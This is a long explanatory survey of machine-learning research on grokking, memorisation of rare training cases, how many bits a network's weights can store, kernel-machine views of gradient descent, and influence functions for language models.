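*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) offers a reason why a network would change after it has memorised its training set and already gets every training answer right. The training loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy, so the network can still lower its loss by producing larger logits. It usually does this by increasing its weights, but weight decay penalises large weights. A circuit is more efficient if it produces larger logits for the same weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights).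 If a general circuit is more efficient than the stored answers, the network can rely more on that circuit and keep the same outputs on the training set with a smaller weight penalty.

Memorising costs more as the training set grows, because each new example needs its own stored answer. A general circuit already handles the new examples, so its cost stays the same. Suppose that storing one answer costs 1 unit of squared weights and an addition circuit costs 1,000 units. With 300 training sums, it is cheaper to memorise. With 3,000, the addition circuit costs only a third as much. The two cost the same at 1,000 sums, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. (The numbers are invented, and the real cost of memorising need not grow in a straight line.)

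Efficiency alone would not cause a delay, so the theory also requires the general circuit to form more slowly than the memorising one. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation where gradient descent adjusted the strengths of two lookup tables, one correct on all inputs and the other only on the training set. Grokking occurred when the table that was correct on all inputs was more efficient but slower to learn. When that table was less efficient, it never took over, and when both tables were equally fast to learn, there was no delay. They don't explain why general circuits form more slowly in real networks.

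They then tested the theory on one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. To measure the weight norm that memorising alone requires, they trained networks on random labels. As the dataset grew, these networks needed a larger weight norm to reach the same logits, while networks that had learned the rule did not. The required norm varied a lot between runs, and some memorising networks needed a smaller one than some networks that had learned the rule.

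The theory also predicts that a network can lose a rule it has already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the sums until they had learned to add, then continued training them on only a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the other sums fell from near perfect to near zero. The researchers call this "ungrokking". Unlike ordinary catastrophic forgetting, it happened without any new examples. The threshold size did not change with the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts, because weight decay penalises both circuits in the same way.

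The frequency argument alone can't explain ungrokking, because the general circuit would still help with every remaining sum, while each stored answer would help with only one.

The theory is less definite about what happens when the two circuits are equally efficient. The network could keep one or both, depending on how quickly outputs grow with the weights. If the output grows in proportion to the weights, the penalty grows with the square of the output, so splitting the output equally between two circuits halves the penalty. If the output grows with the cube of the weights, as in a simple three-layer network, an equal split raises the penalty by about a quarter, so only one circuit should remain.

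Varma and colleagues looked for a mixture by training 200 networks, each on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended in "semi-grokking", a delayed rise to only moderate test accuracy, such as 83%. Many others stayed at moderate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. They suspect that many of the semi-grokked networks would also have generalised fully with more training, so these results are weaker evidence for a stable mixture than the ungrokking experiments are for a critical size.

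### Gradual merging or a sudden find?

Before anyone had published the circuit for modular addition, researchers disagreed about how a network gets from stored answers to a rule. Pope (2022) argued in *Hypothesis*, a forum post, that memorising circuits gradually merge. Two combine into one that handles both cases, which then combines with others until a single circuit covers the whole table. Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the paper on efficiency, thought that the network finds the general circuit more or less by chance and then quickly becomes confident in it. He agreed that most networks probably learn by merging, and thought this explained their smooth loss curves. In his view, grokking happens only in tasks where a network can't find anything useful between memorising and the full rule.

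Pope pointed to a replication in which the test loss started falling at about step 13,000, roughly 10,000 steps before the training loss did. Shah admitted that his account didn't predict this. He suggested testing his account by taking much larger steps once grokking has begun. This should speed up grokking if the network has already found the rule and is only strengthening it slowly because the gradients are tiny. He didn't think Pope's account predicted a speedup, because merging has to happen in sequence.

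Tom Lieberum, later a co-author of Nanda's paper, tried a learning rate (step size) ten times higher on modular addition, and the grokking phase took about 150 steps instead of 1,700. Shah called this "relatively strong evidence" for his view, though Pope didn't see why faster learning would favour either account.

Raising the learning rate gave mixed results. Pope raised it after 1,000 steps and found that a 50-fold increase sped up generalisation, while a tenfold increase prevented it. In both cases, training accuracy first fell to the level of test accuracy, which suggests that the larger steps had destroyed the stored answers. Lieberum found that no increase helped on permutations. On modular division, a rate five times higher worked very well from the start of training, but switching to it once grokking had begun undid the progress. Shah concluded that you can't simply increase the learning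 rate tenfold at that point. These were quick, informal experiments, and the first may have been too easy, since a network trained on x + y could get y + x right by ignoring the order.

*Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, another forum discussion, also reports that networks learn modular arithmetic faster when the learning rate starts relatively high. This matches Lieberum's result for division and suggests the effect is a property of the task as a whole, not a sign that the network has just found a rule.

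Nanda and colleagues' measurements fit neither account completely. The general circuit grows over thousands of epochs, so the network doesn't find it all at once. But Nanda and colleagues tracked one circuit growing at the same five frequencies, not many small circuits merging. Pope's account may better fit the runs with several plateaus. Varma and colleagues speculate that in those runs the network moved through a series of general circuits, each more efficient than the last.

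### Grokking without weight decay

The efficiency theory depends on weight decay, but the run on division modulo 97 that made grokking famous didn't use any. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker effect, which would explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay is reduced. Nanda's networks, however, never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages overfitting).

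Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) offer a different explanation in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. A network trains "lazily" if its weights change so little that its internal features stay almost the same. Its output is then approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where w₀ is the starting weights and ∇f shows how the output responds to each weight. Training such a network with squared error amounts to kernel regression, the method of comparing a new input with stored examples. Two inputs count as similar if the same weight changes affect both outputs, and this similarity measure is fixed before training. If it doesn't suit the task, the network can fit its training examples but not predict new ones. In the later "rich" phase its features change, so its idea of similarity changes too, and it can generalise. On this account, a network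 in the memorising phase is comparing cases with a poor similarity measure.

Kumar and colleagues showed this on a task where the answer depends on only one direction in a list of D numbers. The lazy method needs on the order of D² examples, while a network that learns features needs on the order of D. For D = 100, that is roughly 10,000 examples versus 100. A lazy network trained on an amount between these two should fit the data first and generalise later, and theirs did. They used no weight decay, and the weight norm rose during grokking.

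They could also control the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny changes to the weights can fit the data, so the features change slowly and the delay is long. A small constant eliminated the delay. The same adjustment made grokking gradually disappear in the type of transformer Nanda and colleagues had studied.

This may also explain why grokking can occur outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. They attributed grokking to the size of the weights. Kumar and colleagues argue that large starting weights are just one way to make training lazy. Similarly, *Position* (2025) treats grokking as a special case of bad initialisation. If that is right, the long delay reflects how researchers set up the experiment more than how networks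 normally learn.

The two explanations are compatible. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), training first moves quickly to the lazy solution, then slowly towards the rich one, and weight decay can trigger or speed up the second phase. But *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalisation as unclear.

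### When rounding errors stop learning

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) gives a more mundane reason why many networks don't grok without weight decay, which is rounding error. The softmax function turns a network's logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Computers usually store these numbers with limited precision, so adding anything smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves it unchanged. If a wrong answer's logit is more than about 16 below the correct answer's, it therefore makes no difference to the sum. When this happens for all the wrong answers, the computed loss is exactly zero, and so is the gradient for the correct answer. The network then stops learning from that example.

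Networks get into this state because, after memorising, they can lower the loss just by scaling up all their logits, which doesn't change any answer. Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential with a function that grows much more slowly, and networks then grokked with no regularisation. Their weight norm rose substantially, so grokking doesn't require a shrinking norm. This rules out the simple version of the efficiency idea, in which the network generalises because its weights get smaller, but it doesn't refute the idea itself, which concerns the size of the logits relative to the weights.

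They also changed the training procedure to remove the part of each update that only scales up the logits. The network then generalised quickly, without the initial period of overfitting. When they replaced the usual 113 separate symbols for the numbers with random strings of 14 binary digits, memorising became harder, and training and test accuracy rose together.

Delayed generalisation also occurs outside neural networks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a standard statistical method for fitting curves. So although competition between circuits can explain grokking in transformers, it isn't the cause of every case.

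### Memorising doesn't always come first

Song and Ye (2026) show in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* that whether a network memorises or generalises depends on how quickly it can do each, as well as on its capacity. One would expect a larger network to have more capacity to memorise, and a smaller one to be forced to find the rule. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on modular division and measured how long each took to generalise, and how long each took to memorise the same number of random labels.

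Song and Ye's networks could store about 0.785 bits per weight. Memorising half the table for division modulo 113 takes about 43,000 bits, so a network would need roughly 55,000 weights. But networks somewhat larger than this still generalised without any delay, because memorising is very slow when it takes up much of a network's capacity. According to the formula they fitted to their results, a network with twice the necessary capacity needs about 3,100 epochs to memorise the data, while one with ten times the capacity needs about 37. The time to generalise falls less steeply with size, so beyond some size memorising becomes faster than generalising. Grokking began at roughly that size, though consistently offset from it.

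The formulas also predicted that for moduli above about 168, no size of network would grok consistently. For 197 and 199, no tested size showed a delay in every one of its ten runs. One weakness is that networks may also memorise some examples while they learn the rule, so the measured time to generalise may include time spent memorising.

The smaller networks that could fit the data learned the rule first, even though they had room to store every answer. This makes it difficult to treat grokking, in which networks memorise first and generalise later, as a general account of learning.

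### From arithmetic tables to language models

Arithmetic tasks are unusual because all the possible inputs belong to one small table, and the network has to fill in the missing entries. A network that has grokked addition modulo 113 has no symbol for 114 and can't add modulo 127, so even a perfect test score doesn't show that it can handle inputs of a different kind. The tasks also have one exact rule, with few intermediate solutions between that rule and memorising. Varma and colleagues say their explanation of the sudden jump relies on this gap. They expect language models to contain many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, that vary widely in speed and efficiency. General circuits could then replace less general ones throughout training without a visible jump.

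Language models also usually go through their training data only about once, while the networks in grokking experiments see the same examples thousands of times. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking under these conditions in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters and public training data. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it had become low and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they trained each checkpoint a little further to follow instructions, then tested it on mathematics, code and two kinds of general question answering.

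They report "local" grokking, in which the model's loss on a group of training texts levels off and its performance on similar test questions improves later. They didn't find one moment when the whole model switched from memorising to generalising. The delay between levelling off and improvement was longer for groups that the model learned later. For mathematics and code, the model also had to learn many more texts before its performance improved.

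There are two problems with treating this as the same phenomenon. First, a low loss on a training text doesn't show that the model has stored it. Li and colleagues note that the loss on some texts can level off before the model has trained on them, because it can already predict them from what it has learned elsewhere. Predicting a text this way counts as generalisation under the counterfactual definition. Second, they grouped the test questions by when the model began to get them consistently right, so a jump at that point is partly a result of the grouping.

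In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, each layer sends its input to a few of many small subnetworks. Li and colleagues recorded which subnetworks each training text passed through. After the loss had levelled off, different texts increasingly took similar routes, and this correlated strongly with test performance. This is what one would expect if shared circuits were replacing separate ones, but similar routes don't reveal what the subnetworks compute. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues could write down the rule and remove it to see what happened, but the routes in OLMoE don't allow anything comparable.

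## How much do networks store, and does good generalisation depend on it?

Small transformers discard their stored answers when they grok arithmetic, but networks trained on real photographs don't. They typically get 95 to 100% of their training labels right, even when their test accuracy is only 50 to 80%. Those labels include mistakes and oddities that nothing else in the data would predict, so the networks must have stored them. Some researchers now argue that networks must memorise to generalise well.

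### Why rare cases may be worth storing

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, starts from the fact that real data have a long tail. A class such as "bird" consists of many subgroups, such as a particular species photographed from a particular angle, and a large share of photographs come from subgroups that are individually rare. Many of these subgroups have only one example in the training set. If the right label for such a subgroup can't be inferred from the other examples, a network can label new members correctly only by storing the label of that one example.

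An invented example shows the size of the effect. A training set contains 1,000 photographs, each with one of two possible labels, drawn from a population in which common subgroups supply 70% of photographs. Another 20% come from 200 rare subgroups that each account for one photograph in 1,000. The last 10% are oddities from 100,000 subgroups, each accounting for one in a million. On average, about 74 of the rare subgroups will appear exactly once in the training set, along with about 100 oddities.

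Those 74 subgroups make up 7.4% of future photographs. A network that doesn't store their labels has to guess and gets half of them wrong, which adds 3.7 percentage points to its error. Storing the 100 oddities lowers the error by only 0.005 points. But a single photograph doesn't show whether its subgroup is rare or almost non-existent, so the network has to store all 174 labels to avoid the 3.7 points of error.

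Feldman proves a general version for learners that don't know in advance how common each subgroup is:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of once-seen examples that the learner gets wrong),

where τ is the expected frequency of a subgroup that appeared exactly once. In the example above, τ is about 0.43/1,000. Feldman's own example has 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 training examples, and the frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most common subgroup is a tenth as common as the first. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and τ is about 0.47/50,000. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error about 7 points above the best possible, which is about 15% with ten equally common classes.

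The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. If a subgroup has only one example, that example's label is the best available guess for the subgroup, even if it is wrong. If the subgroup has many examples, the network can infer the right label from the others, and storing a wrong one can do harm.

The argument needs two assumptions. First, storing one member of a subgroup must affect the network's output on the others. Feldman shows that this holds for some simple learners and thinks it is likely for deep networks. Second, the label must not be predictable from the rest of the data. In modular addition, for example, each sum may appear only once, but a network that has learned to add gains nothing by storing it. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) calls it unclear how far such results carry over to more typical datasets.

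### Testing the theory on photographs

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for this effect in real networks by estimating a counterfactual memorisation score for every training image. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained each network on a random 70% of the data, because removing images one at a time would have required millions of training runs.

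About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised images were therefore more useful than average, even though they included outliers and mislabelled photographs.

The theory also predicts that individual memorised images help with particular test images. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs in which the network had memorised the training image (a score of at least 0.25) and that image raised accuracy on one test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images, and 1,298 of those test images depended on only one training image. In MNIST, where the digits vary little and each has thousands of examples, they found only 35 pairs.

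When they removed the training images in these pairs from CIFAR-100 and retrained, overall test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. Memorising these training images therefore helped with a few similar test images and made almost no difference to the rest.

Some of this benefit comes from how people collected the data. The pairs with the strongest influence, above 40 points, were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had a weaker influence, and most of those showed similar objects in unrelated photographs. The pairs are good evidence that memorising helps with rare cases, but the ImageNet pairs involve only 2.92% of the test images, so this effect explains a small part of the network's overall accuracy.

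The network stored the information in its earlier layers, not in a separate table at the end. When Feldman and Zhang kept the earlier layers of one fully trained network and retrained only its last layer on subsets of CIFAR-100, just 38 images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The earlier layers had already placed the memorised images close to others of their class.

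### Learning a rule and its exceptions

In Feldman's theory, storing labels matters only for its effect on predictions for new inputs. But people also want a language model to reproduce facts that no rule predicts, such as the capital of France. Farné and colleagues built their rules-and-facts model to measure how well a network can learn a rule and memorise facts at the same time. Each training input is a list of d random numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label is set by the rule, which takes the sign of a weighted sum of the numbers. The weights are hidden and are the same for every input. With probability ε, the label is a "fact", a random +1 or −1. Nothing in the data marks which labels are facts.

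The memorisation error is the share of training facts that the learner gets wrong, and the generalisation error is the share of new inputs on which its answer differs from the rule's. Random guessing gives 50% on both.

A linear model can't do well on both. If it found the hidden weights exactly, it would follow the rule perfectly and still get half of the facts wrong. Kernel regression can do better because its similarity measure can have two parts. The simplest version is

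K(ρ) = aρ + bρ²,

where ρ is 1 for two identical inputs and close to 0 for two different random ones. With 1,000 numbers per input, ρ is typically about 0.03 for two different inputs, so ρ² is only about 0.001. The second part therefore matters almost only when the learner gets back an input from its training set, and it works like a lookup table. The first part learns the rule.

Regularisation, a penalty of strength λ on large weights, trades one aim for the other. With λ near zero, any kernel with b above zero stores every fact. Raising λ makes the learner forget facts, but it can also improve the rule, because random labels are noise to a learner that is trying to find the hidden weights. For training with squared error, the value of λ that gives the lowest generalisation error is

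λ = max(a(π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − b, 0).

If 10% of the labels are facts, the expression multiplying a is 0.94, so the best λ is zero when b is 0.94a. The learner then stores every fact and learns the rule as well as any of these kernels can. With a smaller b, it has to forget some facts to learn the rule equally well, while with a larger b it stores every fact but learns the rule less well. A very wide ReLU network with a fixed random first layer corresponds to a b of about 0.36a, so it has to forget some facts to learn the rule as well as possible.

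With small amounts of data, storing the facts raises generalisation error only slightly. At about 2.2 training examples per input dimension, the best of these kernels has an error of 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method. The gap grows with more data, because 100 times as much data reduces the kernel's error about tenfold and the best possible error about a hundredfold. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can match the faster rate and still store the facts.

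They also tried a version with CIFAR-10 photographs, where the network had to tell cats from dogs and memorise random labels for 1,228 photographs of cars. They trained the network, froze all but its last layer, and refitted that layer with different values of λ. A random, untrained two-layer network got many of the car labels wrong at the λ that worked best on new cats and dogs. Training the two-layer network reduced this trade-off, and a trained four-layer network got every car label right at its best test accuracy. The test is somewhat easier than the mathematical model because all the facts concern cars and all the rule's examples are cats and dogs, whereas in the model the rule and the facts apply to the same kind of input.

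### Combining rare pieces

Memorised examples can also help with inputs that don't resemble any single one of them. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, show this for a linear model in which each example contains a few features and the answer is the sum of their values.

Shopping receipts work in the same way. Suppose many receipts show that coffee costs 3 and bread costs 2. One receipt lists coffee and saffron for a total of 9, and another lists bread and truffles for 22. A model that fits both exactly has learned that saffron costs 6 and truffles cost 20, so it can price a basket of saffron and truffles at 26, although nobody has bought them together. A model that treats the two unusual receipts as noise gets the price of this basket badly wrong.

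The proof requires each example to have few features, and rare features to be rare enough that most examples contain at most one of them. If saffron and truffles only ever appeared on the same receipt, the model couldn't separate their prices. Random errors in the recorded totals also add up. If their variance is σ², the expected squared error on a new combination of t features that each appeared once is roughly σ²t. The model is linear, so it combines features automatically, and the theory doesn't explain how a network learns to combine them.

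Zhou and colleagues then trained networks to add the values of three images. Most of the images were MNIST digits, but the training data also contained ten handwritten characters from another collection, Omniglot. Each character had a value from 0 to 9 and was shown once. Each test input contained two of these characters, which never appeared together in training.

| How the network processes the images | Test loss, no weight decay | Test loss, strong weight decay |
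|---|---|---|
| Separately, then adds the three outputs | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separately, then one linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separately, then two layers | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| All three together from the start | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Weight decay raised the training loss only slightly, to between 0.02 and 0.05, but made the first three networks much worse on the new combinations. This suggests that they needed the memorised characters, though the strong weight decay could also have harmed them in other ways. The fourth network fitted its training data almost perfectly and still failed on the new combinations, so memorising the pieces isn't enough if the network's design doesn't keep them separate. The test used the same ten images as the training set, so the networks didn't have to recognise new drawings of the characters.

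### How many bits a weight can hold

If storing rare cases is useful, it matters how many a network can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorisation in bits. A language model can compress a text to −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it assigns to the text. They compare this length with the length under a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of the language. If the reference needs 20 bits for a text and the trained model needs 5, the trained model has memorised 15 bits. Text that the reference predicts equally well scores zero, so a sum that anyone who knows arithmetic could work out doesn't count as memorised.

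To find the most a network can store, they trained small GPT-style models on random strings, which contain no patterns to generalise from. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, which is 11 bits per token, or 704 bits per string. As they added strings, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the strings.

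The figure varies between studies. Song and Ye used the same method on their small transformers and got 0.785 bits per weight, and Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2. Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with at most 20 million weights, so applying their result to much larger ones is an extrapolation.

Even so, the figure gives a sense of scale. A model with 8 billion weights could store about 29 billion bits. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens, as one recent model of that size did, it would have room for about 0.002 bits per token, so it couldn't memorise most of its training data.

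This average doesn't rule out storing some texts completely. Suppose a novel has 100,000 tokens and the model needs 3 bits per token beyond what it can predict from general knowledge. The whole book would take 300,000 bits, or about 83,000 weights, which is 0.001% of the model. The model therefore has enough capacity to store a well-known book, and it is not surprising that Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found traces of book passages in Llama 3.1 70B.

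### What happens when the capacity fills

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with deduplicated web text. With small datasets, the models memorised individual passages and did poorly on new text. Test performance got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then improved quickly once the dataset exceeded it, a pattern known as double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages, and that the shared information also works for new text.

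Verbatim copying changed in the same way. With very small training sets, the models could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. With large training sets, they completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so general knowledge could explain the remaining matches. This result may not hold for commercial training data, which contain many duplicates, and Cooper and colleagues found that it did not hold for Wikipedia passages in OLMo 2 32B.

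Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, dispute the idea that generalisation begins only when a model's storage capacity is full. They trained three small transformers on an invented language with six categories of ten words. Each sentence had a core of five words, one from each of five categories in a fixed order, and a word from the sixth category before or after the core. The models trained on half of the 100,000 possible cores.

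A model that has learned the grammar perfectly but hasn't memorised any training sentences needs 20.93 bits per sentence, while one that has learned nothing needs 35.44. Early in training, all three models approached 20.93 bits on training and unseen sentences at the same time, so they were learning the grammar from the start. The smallest model stayed near that level. The two larger models later fell below it on training sentences and got worse on unseen ones, and the largest model showed the strongest effect.

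This result partly supports the capacity account. Recording which half of the cores were in the training set takes about 100,000 bits, or about 28,000 weights at 3.6 bits per weight. By a rough count from their dimensions, the three models had 2,000, 29,000 and 208,000 weights. The smallest, which couldn't store the list, followed the grammar, while the largest, which had plenty of room, memorised the most. But the capacity account is wrong about the order, because none of the three models had to use up its capacity before it could generalise.

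The two experiments also measured different things. Morris and colleagues compared models at the end of training on datasets of different sizes, while Wang and colleagues followed each model through training on one dataset. A model could learn general patterns first and lose them later, and comparing only finished models would miss the early stage. This order is the reverse of grokking, perhaps because a model benefits from partly learned word categories but not from a partly learned addition circuit.

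### When memorising hurts

Wang and colleagues' larger models got worse because a language model stores a sentence by raising its probability, and the probabilities of all possible sentences add up to 1, so raising some means lowering others. In the invented language, a model that gives all its probability to the training half saves just 1 bit on each training sentence, but it gives every unseen sentence a probability of zero. An image classifier assigns probabilities to the labels of each image separately, so it can store the label of one unusual bird without becoming less certain about other photographs.

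The invented language also gave the models nothing useful to memorise. Every core was equally likely and the grammar covered the unseen ones, so knowing which cores had appeared in training didn't help with new sentences. In Feldman's rare subgroups, by contrast, the stored label was the only information available about future members. The models in the language experiment also made about 128 passes through their training data with no weight decay, which gave them much more opportunity to memorise than a language model has in a single pass.

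*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* warns that memorising errors may reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong. Zhou and colleagues expect memorisation to interfere with composition if rare features are mislabelled or happen to occur with features irrelevant to the answer.

These findings are compatible if memorising helps when a stored case is correct, is informative about future inputs, and can't be predicted from the rest of the data. One could test this by adding a few idioms (fixed sentences that break the grammar) to Wang and colleagues' language and repeating them in the test. The larger models should then do better than the smallest one on the idioms, even if they still do worse on new grammatical sentences.

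## Does a prediction depend on a few training examples or on many?

Networks store a lot about individual training cases, but that doesn't show how much they rely on those cases when given a new input. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argued that they essentially just compare new inputs with training cases. A kernel machine has the same form as the kernel regression described earlier: f(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b, with a similarity measure K and a weight aᵢ for each training example xᵢ. Domingos says it "simply memorizes the data", and he proved that gradient descent produces something very close to a kernel machine, whatever the network's design.

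### Deriving the formula

The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose training takes very small steps, so that the weights w change smoothly over time t. Gradient descent then changes them at the rate

dw/dt = Σᵢ eᵢ ∇f(xᵢ),

where ∇f(xᵢ) lists how strongly the output on example i responds to each weight, and eᵢ is the error signal for that example. With squared error, eᵢ is the correct answer minus the network's current answer. A change in the weights also changes the output on any new input x, and by the chain rule this happens at the rate

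df(x)/dt = ∇f(x) · dw/dt = Σᵢ eᵢ ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ).

Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives the final output:

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ ∫ eᵢ ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ) dt,

where f₀ is the untrained network. The product ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ) measures similarity as in lazy training, by whether the same weight changes raise both outputs. Each training example therefore shifts the new answer by an amount that depends on how wrong the network was about that example and how similar the example is to x. Domingos calls the similarity accumulated over training the path kernel.

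He concluded that a network's weights are a superposition of its training examples, stored on top of one another. He thought this helped explain why networks sometimes seem to replay whole training examples, and why their performance can drop quickly on inputs far from any of them. He also doubted that deep networks discover new representations of their data, because he argued that gradient descent only selects from features the network's design already provides.

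### Why the formula fits both storage and rules

Chatterjee and Zielinski's six-weight model, described earlier, shows why this conclusion goes too far. The model is linear, so the similarity of two examples is the dot product of their inputs, and the new example shares one feature with each of the four training examples. In Domingos's sum, each training example contributes 0.2 times the correct answer, for a total of 0.8. We can also say that the model learned a weight of 0.8 for the shared feature and applied it to the new example. Both descriptions are exactly right, so the formula is no reason to prefer the one about stored examples.

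The theorem also covers networks that have learned a task perfectly. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, studied several such cases, along with a harder task in which a network had to recover a shape from its boundary. That network failed on inputs too different from its training data. The formula holds in both situations, so it isn't enough to predict which networks will work far from their training data.

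The similarity measure also matters a great deal because it can itself contain the rule, as in the modular addition example. The path kernel can come to contain the rule because it depends on gradients that change as the network learns. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) tracked the kernel during training in small experiments and found that it increasingly grouped inputs by class. They also point out that the best real networks do much better than kernel machines whose similarity measure is fixed by the random starting weights. Much of the networks' performance therefore seems to come from the similarity measure they learn, which "comparison with stored examples" does not explain.

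There is also a technical objection, which is that each aᵢ in Domingos's version depends on the new input x, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine it is a fixed number. To get his formula into the standard form, Domingos divides each term by the path kernel and multiplies by it again. This makes aᵢ an average of the example's error signal over training, with more weight on the moments when the example was most similar to x. An example that resembled x early in training, while its error was large, will count for more than one that came to resemble x later. Domingos mentions the dependence on x, and Courtois and colleagues call it "difficult to interpret".

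Later work removed some of these limitations. *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) gives a version in which the aᵢ don't depend on x, as long as no example's error signal changes sign during training. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, argue that this condition isn't always enough. They also show, without assuming very small training steps, that a trained network is exactly a sum of kernel machines, one for each step. These combine into a single kernel machine if the error signals stay constant. Bell and colleagues meet this condition for standard classifiers by treating the final conversion to log-probabilities as part of the network, which in effect moves the shrinking error into the similarity measure.

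Guo and colleagues extended the result to training on random batches and to Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent. Their version describes the network's average output over different random batches, with an error proportional to the step size. Its assumptions exclude ReLU networks. All these versions describe training more realistically, but training still determines the similarity measure.

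The formula also doesn't imply that anyone could recover the training examples from the network. Computing the sum requires the training set and the weights at every step of training, but the finished network contains only the final weights. Domingos notes that the space needed to store the network doesn't grow with the number of examples. A large language model has far too little capacity to memorise most of its training data, so most examples can persist only as small contributions to weights they share with other examples.

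The formula is more useful for examining how much each training example contributes to the sum. If most of the sum comes from a few near-copies of the new input, the network is behaving like a store of cases. If thousands of texts about different cases each contribute a little, the network is more likely to have learned something they have in common.

### Estimating the effect of one example

For a large language model, the full sum is far too expensive to calculate. Researchers instead use influence functions, which come from statistics and estimate how the finished model would change if one training example had slightly more weight. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, define the influence of a training text z on a quantity f as

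influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where L(z) is the model's loss on z. For language models, f is usually the log-probability of a particular answer. The Hessian H is a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Extra training on z would push the weights in the direction −∇L(z). Multiplying by H⁻¹ reduces the push in directions where it would badly disturb the fit to the other training data, and ∇f converts the resulting weight change into a change in the answer. Without H⁻¹, the formula is simply one example's contribution to Domingos's sum at the last moment of training.

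A very simple model has one weight and always predicts the same number. If it is trained on 100 numbers that average 5, with a loss of half the squared error, it will predict 5. The influence of another example with the value 15 is 10, and dividing by 100 gives an estimated shift of 0.1, to a prediction of 5.1. Retraining on all 101 numbers would give 5.099, so the estimate is nearly exact.

Neural networks usually have many equally good solutions, and engineers stop training before the weights settle, so H may not have a usable inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace H with a related matrix that always has one. With this change, the method estimates the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit z a little better while keeping its weights and other outputs close to what they were. It no longer estimates the effect of retraining the model from the start. Grosse and colleagues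 expect this to miss major reorganisations during training, such as grokking or the formation of complex circuits. That is a serious limitation here, because the texts that helped a general circuit to form may no longer have much influence once it exists.

The matrix is also enormous. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its matrix has a trillion entries. Grosse and colleagues use an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its matrix mainly from two smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. In this example, the two have two million entries in total. On small networks and a language model with 810 million weights, EK-FAC matched the adjusted-model calculation better than plain gradient similarity did. This shows that EK-FAC works as an approximation of that calculation, but it doesn't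 test whether the calculation captures what happened in training.

### More abstract matches in larger models

Grosse and colleagues applied the method to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion weights, and searched through millions of 512-token training sequences. An influence of 1 means that adding another copy of a sequence would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. In the eight cases they plotted for the largest model, no sequence reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. The researchers concluded that the model had learned the answers from many sequences together, because the answers contained far more information than any one sequence could account for.

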